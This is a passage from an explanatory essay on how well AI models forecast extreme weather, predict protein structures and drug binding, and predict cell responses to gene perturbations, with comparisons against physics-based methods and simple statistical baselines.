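An ensemble avoids the problem because it can give a record a realistic probability even when its mean lies below the record. In the example with a mean of 41, a good ensemble gives the correct 16 per cent chance of a day above 42. Two studies in October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on the records of 2022.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2, the predecessor of WeatherNext 3, scored 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherGen, the operational version of another Google system, scored 21 per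 cent better. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI systems.

Part of this advantage comes from a known fault of physics ensembles, whose members are too similar near the ground. When Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics ensemble with a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier years, it missed as few records as the AI systems and its Brier score improved by 14 per cent. The AI systems still had better scores.

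Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They set the threshold first at the old record and then further beyond it in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month. Their main score used all days but assessed only the part of each forecast beyond the threshold. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble at the old heat record and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it.

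The AI systems' growing advantage on heat came mainly from avoiding false alarms. Only 28 cases in the whole year exceeded the higher threshold, and the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. The results for cold are stronger evidence that the AI systems can forecast beyond local records. Two days ahead, all four did better than the physics ensemble on the 203 cases where the temperature fell that far below the old record.

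For wind at the old record, three of the four models were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics ensemble two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of Google's system, was 29 per cent worse. The advantage of the three shrank for winds further beyond the record and for longer forecasts. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of them were about 5 per cent worse than the ensemble, and only one was still better.

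### Which dataset counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so these studies scored forecasts against reconstructions. These were the ERA5 reanalysis, on a grid of about 31 kilometres, and ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the starting state of HRES and has a grid of about 9 kilometres. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the main AI models against ERA5, and scored HRES against the operational analysis.

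The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking of models, especially in mountains. Suppose the operational analysis gives 38 degrees for a valley, while ERA5, whose coarser grid blends in the cooler slopes, gives 36. A model trained on ERA5 might forecast 36.2 and a model tuned to the operational analysis 37.8. Each forecast is off by 0.2 degrees when checked against its own model's dataset and by 1.8 when checked against the other. If the old record is 37, the valley sets a new record only in the operational analysis. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

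Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored single-valued forecasts for 2020. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. For heat, the ranking still reversed in cases where an AI model and HRES had both correctly forecast a record. This weakens a check that Zhang and colleagues made to address the forecaster's dilemma. They found HRES better than GraphCast in cases where both forecast a record, but they used the operational analysis as the truth.

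The dataset used as truth also affects the ensemble results. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, both tuned to the operational analysis, clearly beat the physics ensemble when Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against that analysis. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for record heat three days ahead. Conversely, some of the heat advantage that Van Velthoven and colleagues found may arise because they took the old records from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from the physics model's.

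Thermometer readings are a more independent test, although both reconstructions also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 outperformed the physics ensemble on record heat by 10 per cent three days ahead and by 19 per cent half a day later. About half the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, while 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble.

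### Where the critics' claim still holds

A single-number forecast from a network trained to reduce squared error will usually understate a record event. The number may be the best estimate of the average, but that does not help someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

The evidence on wind also favours the critics more than the evidence on temperature does. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the single-valued AI forecasts at every lead time, whichever dataset served as truth. Scoring only the days when records occurred may explain some of this, because blurring flattens narrow peaks of wind more than broad areas of heat. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only cases where both kinds of model forecast a wind record, the AI models did better against ERA5.

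The October studies do not address FourCastNet's failure on the strongest tropical cyclones, so that result stands. Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. AI models generally predict the paths of cyclones better than physics models do but tend to underestimate the strongest storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared forecasts of storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than physics models overall but worse on rare tracks that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

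In a changed climate, learning from other regions will help only while some region has already had similar weather. Records from Seville may help a network predict the weather of a hotter Manchester, but no region provides such a precedent for the hottest places on Earth. A forecast for the next few days is less affected, because its starting state already contains most of the warming. Earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite found that AI models' short-range skill was relatively robust under climate change.

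A simulation that runs for decades has to generate extreme events on its own. Some researchers hope to use fast AI models to simulate thousands of years of weather and count how often the worst storms occur. If the simulated storms never grow much stronger than those in the forty years of training data, even ten thousand simulated years will not show how often to expect a stronger one.

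## Proteins and drug binding

In 2019, Succi and Coveney called two problems very hard: weather forecasting and protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and it usually folds into a compact shape that determines much of what it does. Less than two years later, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest that tests predictions against newly determined structures held back by the organisers. AlphaFold's median error along the backbone of the chain was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's was almost three. Related programs also predict how a drug binds to a protein, but they have done much worse on unfamiliar cases.

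### Why folding looked hopeless

If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids can take three orientations, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins of this size fold in seconds or less. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this contradiction in 1969 and concluded that a protein cannot find its shape by searching at random.

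Finding a protein's folded shape is much easier than trying every possible shape. A partly correct shape usually has a lower energy than a wrong one, so correct pieces tend to persist while the rest of the chain keeps moving. If each of the 100 links could settle independently of the others, the chain would need only about 300 trials. Real links affect one another, so the true difficulty lies between 300 trials and a search of every shape.

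Simulating the process from the laws of motion is possible but slow. The atoms vibrate so fast that each step of the calculation covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps, as Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*.

### Contacts recorded by evolution

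DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures. The model predicts a protein's structure without searching through shapes or simulating folding. Its most important input, besides the protein's own sequence, is a set of related sequences from other species.

Related sequences help because they contain information about which distant parts of the chain touch. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and their opposite charges attract. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 weakens the protein unless another reverses the charge at position 75, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If each position is positive in half of the related proteins and negative in the rest, two independent positions would have like charges in about half of the proteins, while a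 pair in contact might have like charges in only 5 per cent.

Correlated changes between positions in related protein sequences can mislead, because if position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2010, researchers found statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones, and began to work out protein shapes from the direct ones. David Baker's group found that one correct contact for every twelve amino acids could be enough to find the overall fold. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure from related sequences with a single trained network, in which any two positions can influence each other.

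Folding is non-local along the chain, but the data already contained much of the non-local information. AlphaFold's designers used biological theory to find it, choosing related sequences as an input based on the idea that natural selection preserves contacts. They also built in some geometry, such as the lengths of chemical bonds, but the network contains no law for the forces between atoms.

Coveney and Highfield's description of AlphaFold as a look-up table is hard to reconcile with how well it generalizes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that AlphaFold 2 also performed well on difficult proteins with no relative in the Protein Data Bank. It did worse on orphan proteins, which have too few known relatives for sequence comparison to show which amino acids are in contact. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold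 Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories have determined.

### The final shape and the folding process

Hansen and Succi reply that AlphaFold predicts the end state of folding, not the process. They argue that insights useful for treating neurological diseases require the whole trajectory by which a chain folds, but they allow that AlphaFold may bridge this gap in five or ten years.

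The trajectory of a single protein chain is chaotic and differs from one molecule to the next, so biologists don't need to predict it exactly. They want to know which shapes a protein takes, how often it takes each one, and how fast it moves between them. The first two are long-run statistics that depend, at equilibrium, on free energy, which combines a shape's energy with the number of ways its atoms can be arranged. At room temperature, a shape whose free energy is 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower than another's is ten times as common.

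Early attempts to predict several shapes of a protein altered AlphaFold's inputs to vary its predictions. *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics*, a 2026 survey, points out that this does not guarantee a sample with the shapes in their physical proportions. Newer programs train on data about protein motion. The best known is Microsoft's BioEmu, which Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*. It combines AlphaFold's internal representation of a sequence with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample in small steps. Its developers trained it first on predicted structures, then on 200 milliseconds of simulated motion and 500,000 measurements of protein stability. It can produce 1,000 shapes of a 300-amino-acid protein in less than an hour.

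BioEmu's reported error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which means its estimate of the ratio between two shapes of a protein can be off by a factor of about five. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, this figure covers differences between the stable shapes of proteins similar to those in training, and the effect of single mutations on stability. It does not cover drug binding or the speed of any change.

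Zha and colleagues tested BioEmu independently. For 39 of 50 proteins, its pattern of stiff and flexible regions agreed well with simulations that were not in its training data. BioEmu also produced both shapes for nine of ten proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. However, it gave the bound shape more often, even though no other molecule was present and the unbound shape should have been more stable. The same bias appears in the Protein Data Bank and in AlphaFold's predictions, so it probably comes from which structures laboratories had collected.

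BioEmu also failed to distinguish cancer-driving mutations from harmless ones in three proteins. The cancer-driving mutations should have changed the mixture of shapes more, but in two of the proteins some harmless mutations changed it more. *OriDynamics* (2026) describes a program that extends such predictions from single proteins to complexes of several molecules. Its main comparisons cover the breadth of the mixture and the flexibility of the atoms, and a program can get both right while giving the shapes in the wrong proportions.

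Programs like BioEmu have therefore narrowed but not closed the gap that Hansen and Succi describe. They quickly predict a range of shapes, and sometimes how common each one is, but not the order in which a chain passes through them or how long this takes. Much of BioEmu's information about motion also comes from physics-based simulations.

### Activity cliffs

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and its potency depends largely on how tightly it binds. In an activity cliff, a tiny change to the molecule greatly changes its potency. A thousandfold change in binding strength corresponds to a difference in binding energy of only about 4 kilocalories per mole, a twentieth of the energy of a carbon-carbon single bond.

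Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) give a simulated example in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They placed the sugar glucose in the pocket of an enzyme that binds it, then added methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms each) one at a time. Unmodified glucose was in the pocket for 91 per cent of the simulation. This fell to 81 per cent with one methyl group and 6 per cent with two. With three, the sugar did not bind.

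In 2016, Coveney and colleagues argued that, because of such cliffs, machine learning from all known drugs and their targets was liable to fail. They compared the relation between structure and potency to their fractal landscape. In 2020, Coveney and Highfield wrote that cliffs were one reason machine learning remained largely unsuccessful at predicting binding. They argued that capturing cliffs would take inordinate amounts of data that nobody was likely to collect.

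How rugged the relation between a ligand's structure and its binding looks depends on how one describes the problem. By chemical formula alone, glucose with one methyl group is almost the same as glucose with two, and the formula doesn't explain why one binds and the other does not. In three dimensions the explanation may be simple, for example that the second group has no room or blocks a hydrogen bond. Atoms attract and repel each other by the same rules in every pocket, so a program that learned those rules could use examples from all proteins to predict a cliff in a new one. A program could instead learn where similar ligands sat in similar proteins and put the new one in the same place, which works well for familiar cases but misses cliffs.

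### Altered binding sites

Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein and the position of its ligand together, using the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are within 2 ångströms, on average, of their true positions. On PoseBusters, a standard test, AlphaFold 3 was correct in about 81 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier learned method. When given the pocket's location, it was correct in 93 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent for AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that fits ligands into pockets using a simple formula for the forces.

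Masters and colleagues altered a protein so that its ligand should no longer bind, to test whether four co-folding models had learned the physics. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the eleven amino acids that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with the bulky phenylalanine, and finally with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. They also simulated each altered protein to find how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

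| Replacement in CDK2 | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the correct place |
| Glycine | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | ATP still in or near the pocket, entirely inside it in two models |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

Some predictions contained overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but the result was similar for MEK1, whose structure with its ligand was not in that data. Three of the four models put MEK1's ligand in almost the same position however the researchers altered the pocket, and the fourth misplaced it even in the unaltered pocket.

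They then applied the same changes to 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were after the change. This error also occurred at high confidence. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78 per cent were correct for the original proteins, and 42 to 52 per cent still had the ligand in its original position after the pocket was altered.

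The glycine test is weaker evidence than the other two, because ATP still bound to that protein 42 per cent of the time in the simulation. The simulations are also imperfect, since they kept ATP in its natural pocket only 61 per cent of the time. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the ligand does not bind. But the model could have put it anywhere on the protein's surface, and one that had learned the forces would probably not have left it in a pocket filled with bulky side chains.

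Masters and colleagues give a likely reason for the failure. A protein with eleven altered amino acids still has the same closest relatives, so the search for related sequences and structures probably returns the same results as before, leaving much of the models' input unchanged. The related sequences that made AlphaFold so good at folding are misleading here because none of them has had its binding pocket deliberately destroyed.

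Changes to the ligand gave more mixed results. As the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1, another model, moved it out after the first group. The researchers regarded this as the right response, although their own simulation kept that molecule bound 81 per cent of the time. They also replaced the negatively charged end of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out after the third positive charge, while the other two models hardly moved it.

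### Similarity to the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues tested four co-folding models on 2,600 complexes with unaltered proteins, all published after the models' training data ended in September 2021. For each complex, they found the most similar case in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, based on how well the pockets matched and how much the two ligands overlapped in shape and chemistry. All four models succeeded more often on complexes that were more similar to their training data.

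Most new structures resemble earlier ones. Three-quarters of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity, as did 87 per cent of the complexes in PoseBusters, which explains much of the models' success on that test. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (September 2026) reports results for 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29 per cent of them, and three newer models on 16 to 28 per cent. The paper's method raised the weaker models' success rates, but none above AlphaFold 3's. With only 90 ligands, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

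Škrinjar and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with a simple form of forecasting by analogue. For each complex, they took the most similar training case, modelled the new protein on the old one, and put the new ligand where the old one had been. For complexes very similar to a training case, this placed ligands almost as accurately as AlphaFold 3 did. The comparison favours copying, because choosing the best case required knowing the correct structure. Even so, AI weather models are far better than any search for analogues, and co-folding models do not have a comparable lead.

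Škrinjar and colleagues found that the models usually identify the right pocket even when their predictions fail, and conclude that the difficulty lies in placing an unfamiliar ligand in a familiar pocket. They attribute part of this difficulty to a shortage of data. The models did better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use. Boltz-2, which trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, did not generalize noticeably better than Boltz-1, probably because most new structures resemble old ones. For folding, AlphaFold 2 could use billions of protein sequences as well as the known structures. No comparable record exists for drugs, because most of them are synthetic molecules that proteins did not evolve to bind.

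### Newer models

OpenBind, a British project that aims to build the world's largest collection of drug–protein structures, released its own co-folding model, OpenBind-0, in August 2026 together with 717 new structures. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) summarizes the results. The model made 25 predictions for each ligand and was scored by how often at least one was correct. It scored 92 per cent on a protease from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, but 28 per cent on FatA, an enzyme that makes fatty acids, where the best model scored 39. Co-folding models scored below 10 per cent on an enzyme that copies the genetic material of the dengue and Zika viruses. That enzyme is very flexible and unlike the proteins in the training data, and the models often failed even to find its pocket. Further training on structures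 of the target helped in some cases but not others.

The strongest results come from Isomorphic Labs' Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE. *The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine unlocks a new frontier beyond AlphaFold* (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) reports a success rate more than double AlphaFold 3's on the least similar complexes in Škrinjar and colleagues' collection. For 15 years, researchers had believed that drugs could use only one pocket on the protein cereblon, and experiments had only just revealed a second. IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone.

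Poor performance on unfamiliar complexes is therefore not a permanent limit of machine learning. What caused the improvement is unclear, because the company has not disclosed how IsoDDE works. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'* (2026), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance" and inferred from its results on unfamiliar molecules that the company had done something quite new. Another scientist wondered how much private data from drug companies had contributed. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, thinks such data were not essential, judging by the gains his own team is making. The company mentions public, synthetic and licensed data, and the synthetic data might come from physics-based simulation.

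### Calculating binding from physics

A theory-based alternative is to simulate the protein, the ligand and the surrounding water and calculate how strongly they bind. In one common method, free-energy perturbation, the program gradually turns one ligand into another, once in the pocket and once in water, and calculates the free energy each change requires. If the change requires 2.0 kilocalories per mole in the pocket and 3.4 in water, the second ligand binds more strongly by 1.4, which makes it about ten times as potent. Activity cliffs are no special obstacle, because the simulation calculates the fit of each molecule anew.

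The motion of the atoms is chaotic, so two simulations with slightly different starting velocities can give different answers. Coveney and Highfield recommend averaging over an ensemble of simulations, sometimes as many as 50. They report that on a supercomputer this gives accurate and reproducible binding strengths within a few hours, fast enough to rank the available drugs for a particular patient. Averaging reduces only random error, so if the formula for the forces between atoms is slightly wrong, every simulation will have the same error and averaging won't correct it. On well-studied proteins the typical error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of five in binding strength, and it can be much larger if the simulation starts from the wrong structure.

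The need for a good starting structure also limits docking, the faster method that AutoDock Vina uses. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the true shape of each protein with its ligand bound, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were no harder physically. But that shape is known only after the experiment that the prediction is supposed to replace. When they used protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 3 instead, docking also got worse as the complexes became less similar to the training data. Small errors in a side chain's position can ruin the result.

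Learned models now compete with physics-based methods at predicting binding strength too. Boltz-2 predicts it directly, and Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE can surpass free-energy perturbation on public benchmarks, in a fraction of the time and without an experimental structure. These benchmarks consist largely of series of closely related molecules, where small changes matter most, so the result counts against the 2016 warning. But the benchmarks also concern well-studied proteins. Comparing results by similarity to the training data, as was done for structures, would show how far the advantage extends.

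In *Physics-informed deep learning* (2026), Xie, Wang and colleagues distinguished three ways to combine learning with physics: constraining a network's output, building physical symmetries into its design, and describing its inputs in physical and chemical terms. Chemical steering belongs to the first group. It applies simple rules, such as that atoms must not overlap, while the model generates a structure. In OpenBind-0 it raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically possible from 48 to 61 per cent. Boltz-1x, a steered version of Boltz-1, produced far fewer physically impossible structures, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that it placed ligands correctly no more often than Boltz-1 and depended just as much on similar training cases.

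Another combination uses a learned protein structure and a physics-inspired formula to choose the ligands. Researchers have docked large numbers of molecules into AlphaFold 2's predicted structures and tested the most promising ones in the laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that these searches found about as many new ligands as searches using experimental structures, and that the ligands were of similar quality. AlphaFold 2's structures had looked worse than experimental ones when used to reproduce the positions of known ligands. The paper suggests that the predicted structures may show other natural shapes of the binding pocket, which suit different molecules.

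## Cells, patients and epidemics

A molecule that binds tightly to its target can still fail as a drug, because its effect depends on the rest of the cell and the rest of the body. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation that runs a yearly contest in predicting how cells behave, reports in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that about 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials because they do too little or have unintended side effects. Forecasting cells, patients and epidemics poses harder problems of both theory and data than forecasting the weather.

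### Why living systems are harder than weather

Weather forecasters can use the equations of fluid motion instead of neural networks, but biologists have no agreed equations for a cell. *Perspective* states that biology has "almost no general laws". Coveney and colleagues made the same point in 2016, although they noted that the ecologist Robert May once compared the Hardy–Weinberg law to Newton's first law. The Hardy–Weinberg law gives the proportions of people with zero, one or two copies of a gene variant in a population that mates at random, but it is far from a theory of disease.

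In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a theory-based model of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They linked 28 models of separate processes, such as copying DNA, and took more than 1,900 measured quantities from the literature. The model predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene, and was correct for 79 per cent of the genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for it.

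Medical data are also scarcer than they look. Coveney and colleagues estimated that describing a human body at roughly atomic resolution would take some 10³² bits, far more than any medical dataset contains. As with other high-dimensional systems, that number alone is not enough to work out how much data a model needs, and the shortage of comparable cases is a more serious problem. The AI weather models learned from 58,000 successive states of one atmosphere, in which the same laws hold everywhere, whereas a patient may take a drug once, and the next patient has a different genome, diet and medical history.

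Unlike the atmosphere, people also react to forecasts. A warning that hospitals will overflow may keep enough people at home to prevent the overflow.

### Averages and individual patients

Coveney and colleagues compared predicting a patient's reaction to a drug from the mean response of a thousand others to forecasting a day's weather by averaging past records for that date. They are right about the limits of averages. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 8 between patients. Data from a thousand patients would give the average to within about 0.25 units, but the next patient's response would still typically differ from it by 8, and data from a million patients would not reduce that difference.

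But data-driven methods can give more weight to patients who resemble the new one instead of using the overall average, much as AI weather models use the current state of the air and not the average for the date. Finding enough similar patients is difficult. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as smoking or diabetes, have about a million combinations, so in a dataset of a thousand patients, nearly all of them would have no patients. The forecaster therefore has to assume some structure, for example that the effects of the characteristics can be added together.

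Clinical records, however numerous, also cannot show how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Suppose 60 per cent of patients in a trial recover with a drug and 40 per cent without it. The drug may help 20 per cent of patients and harm nobody, or it may help 60 per cent and harm the other 40 per cent. Both possibilities fit the results because no patient is observed both with and without the drug. For a chronic condition, a doctor can switch one patient on and off the drug several times, but that does not work for a heart attack. Choosing between the two possibilities requires some knowledge of how patients who benefit differ from those who do not.

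### Cells with a gene switched off

Cells are easier to experiment on. In Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a different gene up or down in each of many cells, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in every cell. Several groups have trained large neural networks, called single-cell foundation models, on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of such experiments without doing them.

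Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. Their first dataset came from a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other half. They repeated this with five random splits.

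The baseline was a rule that adds the two single effects. If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after turning up gene A and 4.5 after turning up gene B, the rule predicts 6 + 4.5 − 5 = 5.5 for the pair. Every model had a substantially larger error than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule was hard to beat because interactions were uncommon. Among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 (4 per cent) that clearly departed from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. Deep networks should be good at identifying these nonlinear cases, but none of the networks did so better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

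They then tested the models that could make predictions about the effects of turning down or changing genes absent from training. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the genes in the training set. The best predictor was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells added little.

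Weak baselines had hidden the problem. In the original tests of scGPT, one of the foundation models, the linear model apparently predicted no change for any new gene, which made it easy to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, which they describe as all coming from cancer cell lines, but others have had similar results. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets and found them about equally good. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found a simple method that beat the leading deep networks.

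Defenders of deep learning object to the way these studies score predictions. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so a model that predicts the same gene activity as in an untreated cell is already nearly right. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 13 methods on 25 datasets, found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and measured gene activity for most datasets, with little difference between models. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common metrics give high scores to uninformative average predictions, and that better-calibrated metrics would show which models have learned something. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that a large model beat its competitors in every setting tested. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*,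 a recent review, describes the question as unsettled.

The objection is fair, but most of the models still do poorly when scored only on the changes. Li and colleagues used 24 measures, including several of this kind, and found that one deep network, PerturbNet, was best at identifying which genes respond, but that no method predicted responses consistently well in a new type of cell. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that outperforms three well-known deep models in unfamiliar cell lines.

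*The Delta Gap* (2026) tests forecasting by analogue, which predicts the effect of a new gene by averaging the measured effects of the most similar genes in the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.21 when a network chose the similar genes, and 0.59 when the researchers chose them using the true answer. The training data therefore contain useful analogues, but the network could not identify them in advance.

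### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute's contest tests predictions against experimental results that the organisers withhold, as CASP does for proteins. In 2025 the organisers measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and asked entrants to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams took part. On one of the three measures, average error across all genes, almost all the models did worse than a naive baseline. The scoring did not penalise this, so the best teams concentrated on the other two measures, where they made real progress. The winners, who combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three measures.

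The organisers made the task harder for 2026, as Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains. Teams had to predict the effects of 300 genes in cell lines for which they received data only on undisturbed cells. This is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that do not grow in culture, are difficult to experiment on. The score averaged six measures, scaled so that predicting the average response earns 0 and repeating the real experiment earns 1.

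The team from the sequencing company Illumina won with 0.44, followed by two independent researchers (0.33) and the drug company Xaira (0.33), according to NetEase's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median score on the earlier public leaderboard was 0.07. The best models clearly beat the naive baseline but are less than halfway to matching an experiment.

All the leading teams whose methods NetEase describes began with analogues, the measured responses of other cell lines, and adjusted them to the new cells. Experimenters had already turned down 277 of the 300 genes in a well-studied leukaemia line, and 298 in two other lines. Even Xaira, whose foundation model was trained on more than 37 million cells, combined its output with measured responses.

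*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records how much each step contributed to one competition entry. AI agents did most of the work, and the researchers had little experience in the field. Averaging the responses in related cell lines scored 0.108. Weighting each line by its similarity to the new cell line, and enlarging the predicted effects, raised the score to 0.132. Predicting the size of a response separately from its direction raised it to 0.179, and about three weeks of further refinements raised it to 0.234. Larger neural networks, with up to 190 million weights, did not replace this pipeline. On the three cell lines kept for the final, the entry scored 0.220 and came 102nd of 807.

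The main obstacle here is extrapolating from a few familiar kinds of cell to unfamiliar ones. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* describes the available experiments as short-term and concentrated in a narrow set of cell lines, and adding more cells from the same lines does little to fix that. Illumina (2026) credits its victory to its own experiments, which cover more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up assembled 222 public datasets from 86 cellular contexts. The teams also used different methods, so the results do not prove that variety made the difference, but they are consistent with the experiments in which Panda improved as the number of distinct chaotic systems rose.

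### Disease risk from genomes

Geneticists deal with the huge number of variable positions in the genome by assuming that their effects add. A polygenic score is the sum

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing each variant with the trait across a large number of people. They need no theory of what the variants do.

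Individual genetic variants predict very little. *Personalization of medical treatments in oncology* (Bizzarri, Fedeli and colleagues, 2021), a critique of personalized medicine, points out that a variant rarely raises the risk of a disease by more than 50 per cent, and that such variants have added little to ordinary risk prediction. Scores that combine many variants predict better. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues combined 6.6 million variants into a score for coronary heart disease and found that 8 per cent of people had at least three times the risk of the rest. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people to build a score for height from about 12,000 variants. The score accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

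A standard approximation shows why sample size matters so much. If common variants together account for a share h² of the variation in a trait, a score trained on N people accounts for about

R² = h² / (1 + M/(N h²))

M is the number of independent stretches of the genome, about 60,000 for Europeans. With a heritability (h²) of 0.5, a study of 10,000 people gives an R² of 0.04, one of 100,000 gives 0.23 and one of a million gives 0.45. Because genetic effects are assumed to be additive, the number of people needed to reach a given R² grows in proportion to M rather than exponentially, which avoids the curse of dimensionality.

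Interactions between variants would bring the problem back, because 60,000 stretches of DNA form 1.8 billion pairs. If those pairs accounted for a tenth of the variation, capturing half of that tenth would, by the same formula, take data from 18 billion people, more than are alive today.

A sum of separate effects can capture much of an interaction. Suppose a trait appears only in people who carry both of two independent variants, each of which half the population carries. The best additive score gives half a point for each variant and still accounts for two-thirds of the variation, though the share falls with rarer variants. A linear score can therefore predict fairly well even when the biology is highly nonlinear, which may also help explain why additive rules do well in cells.

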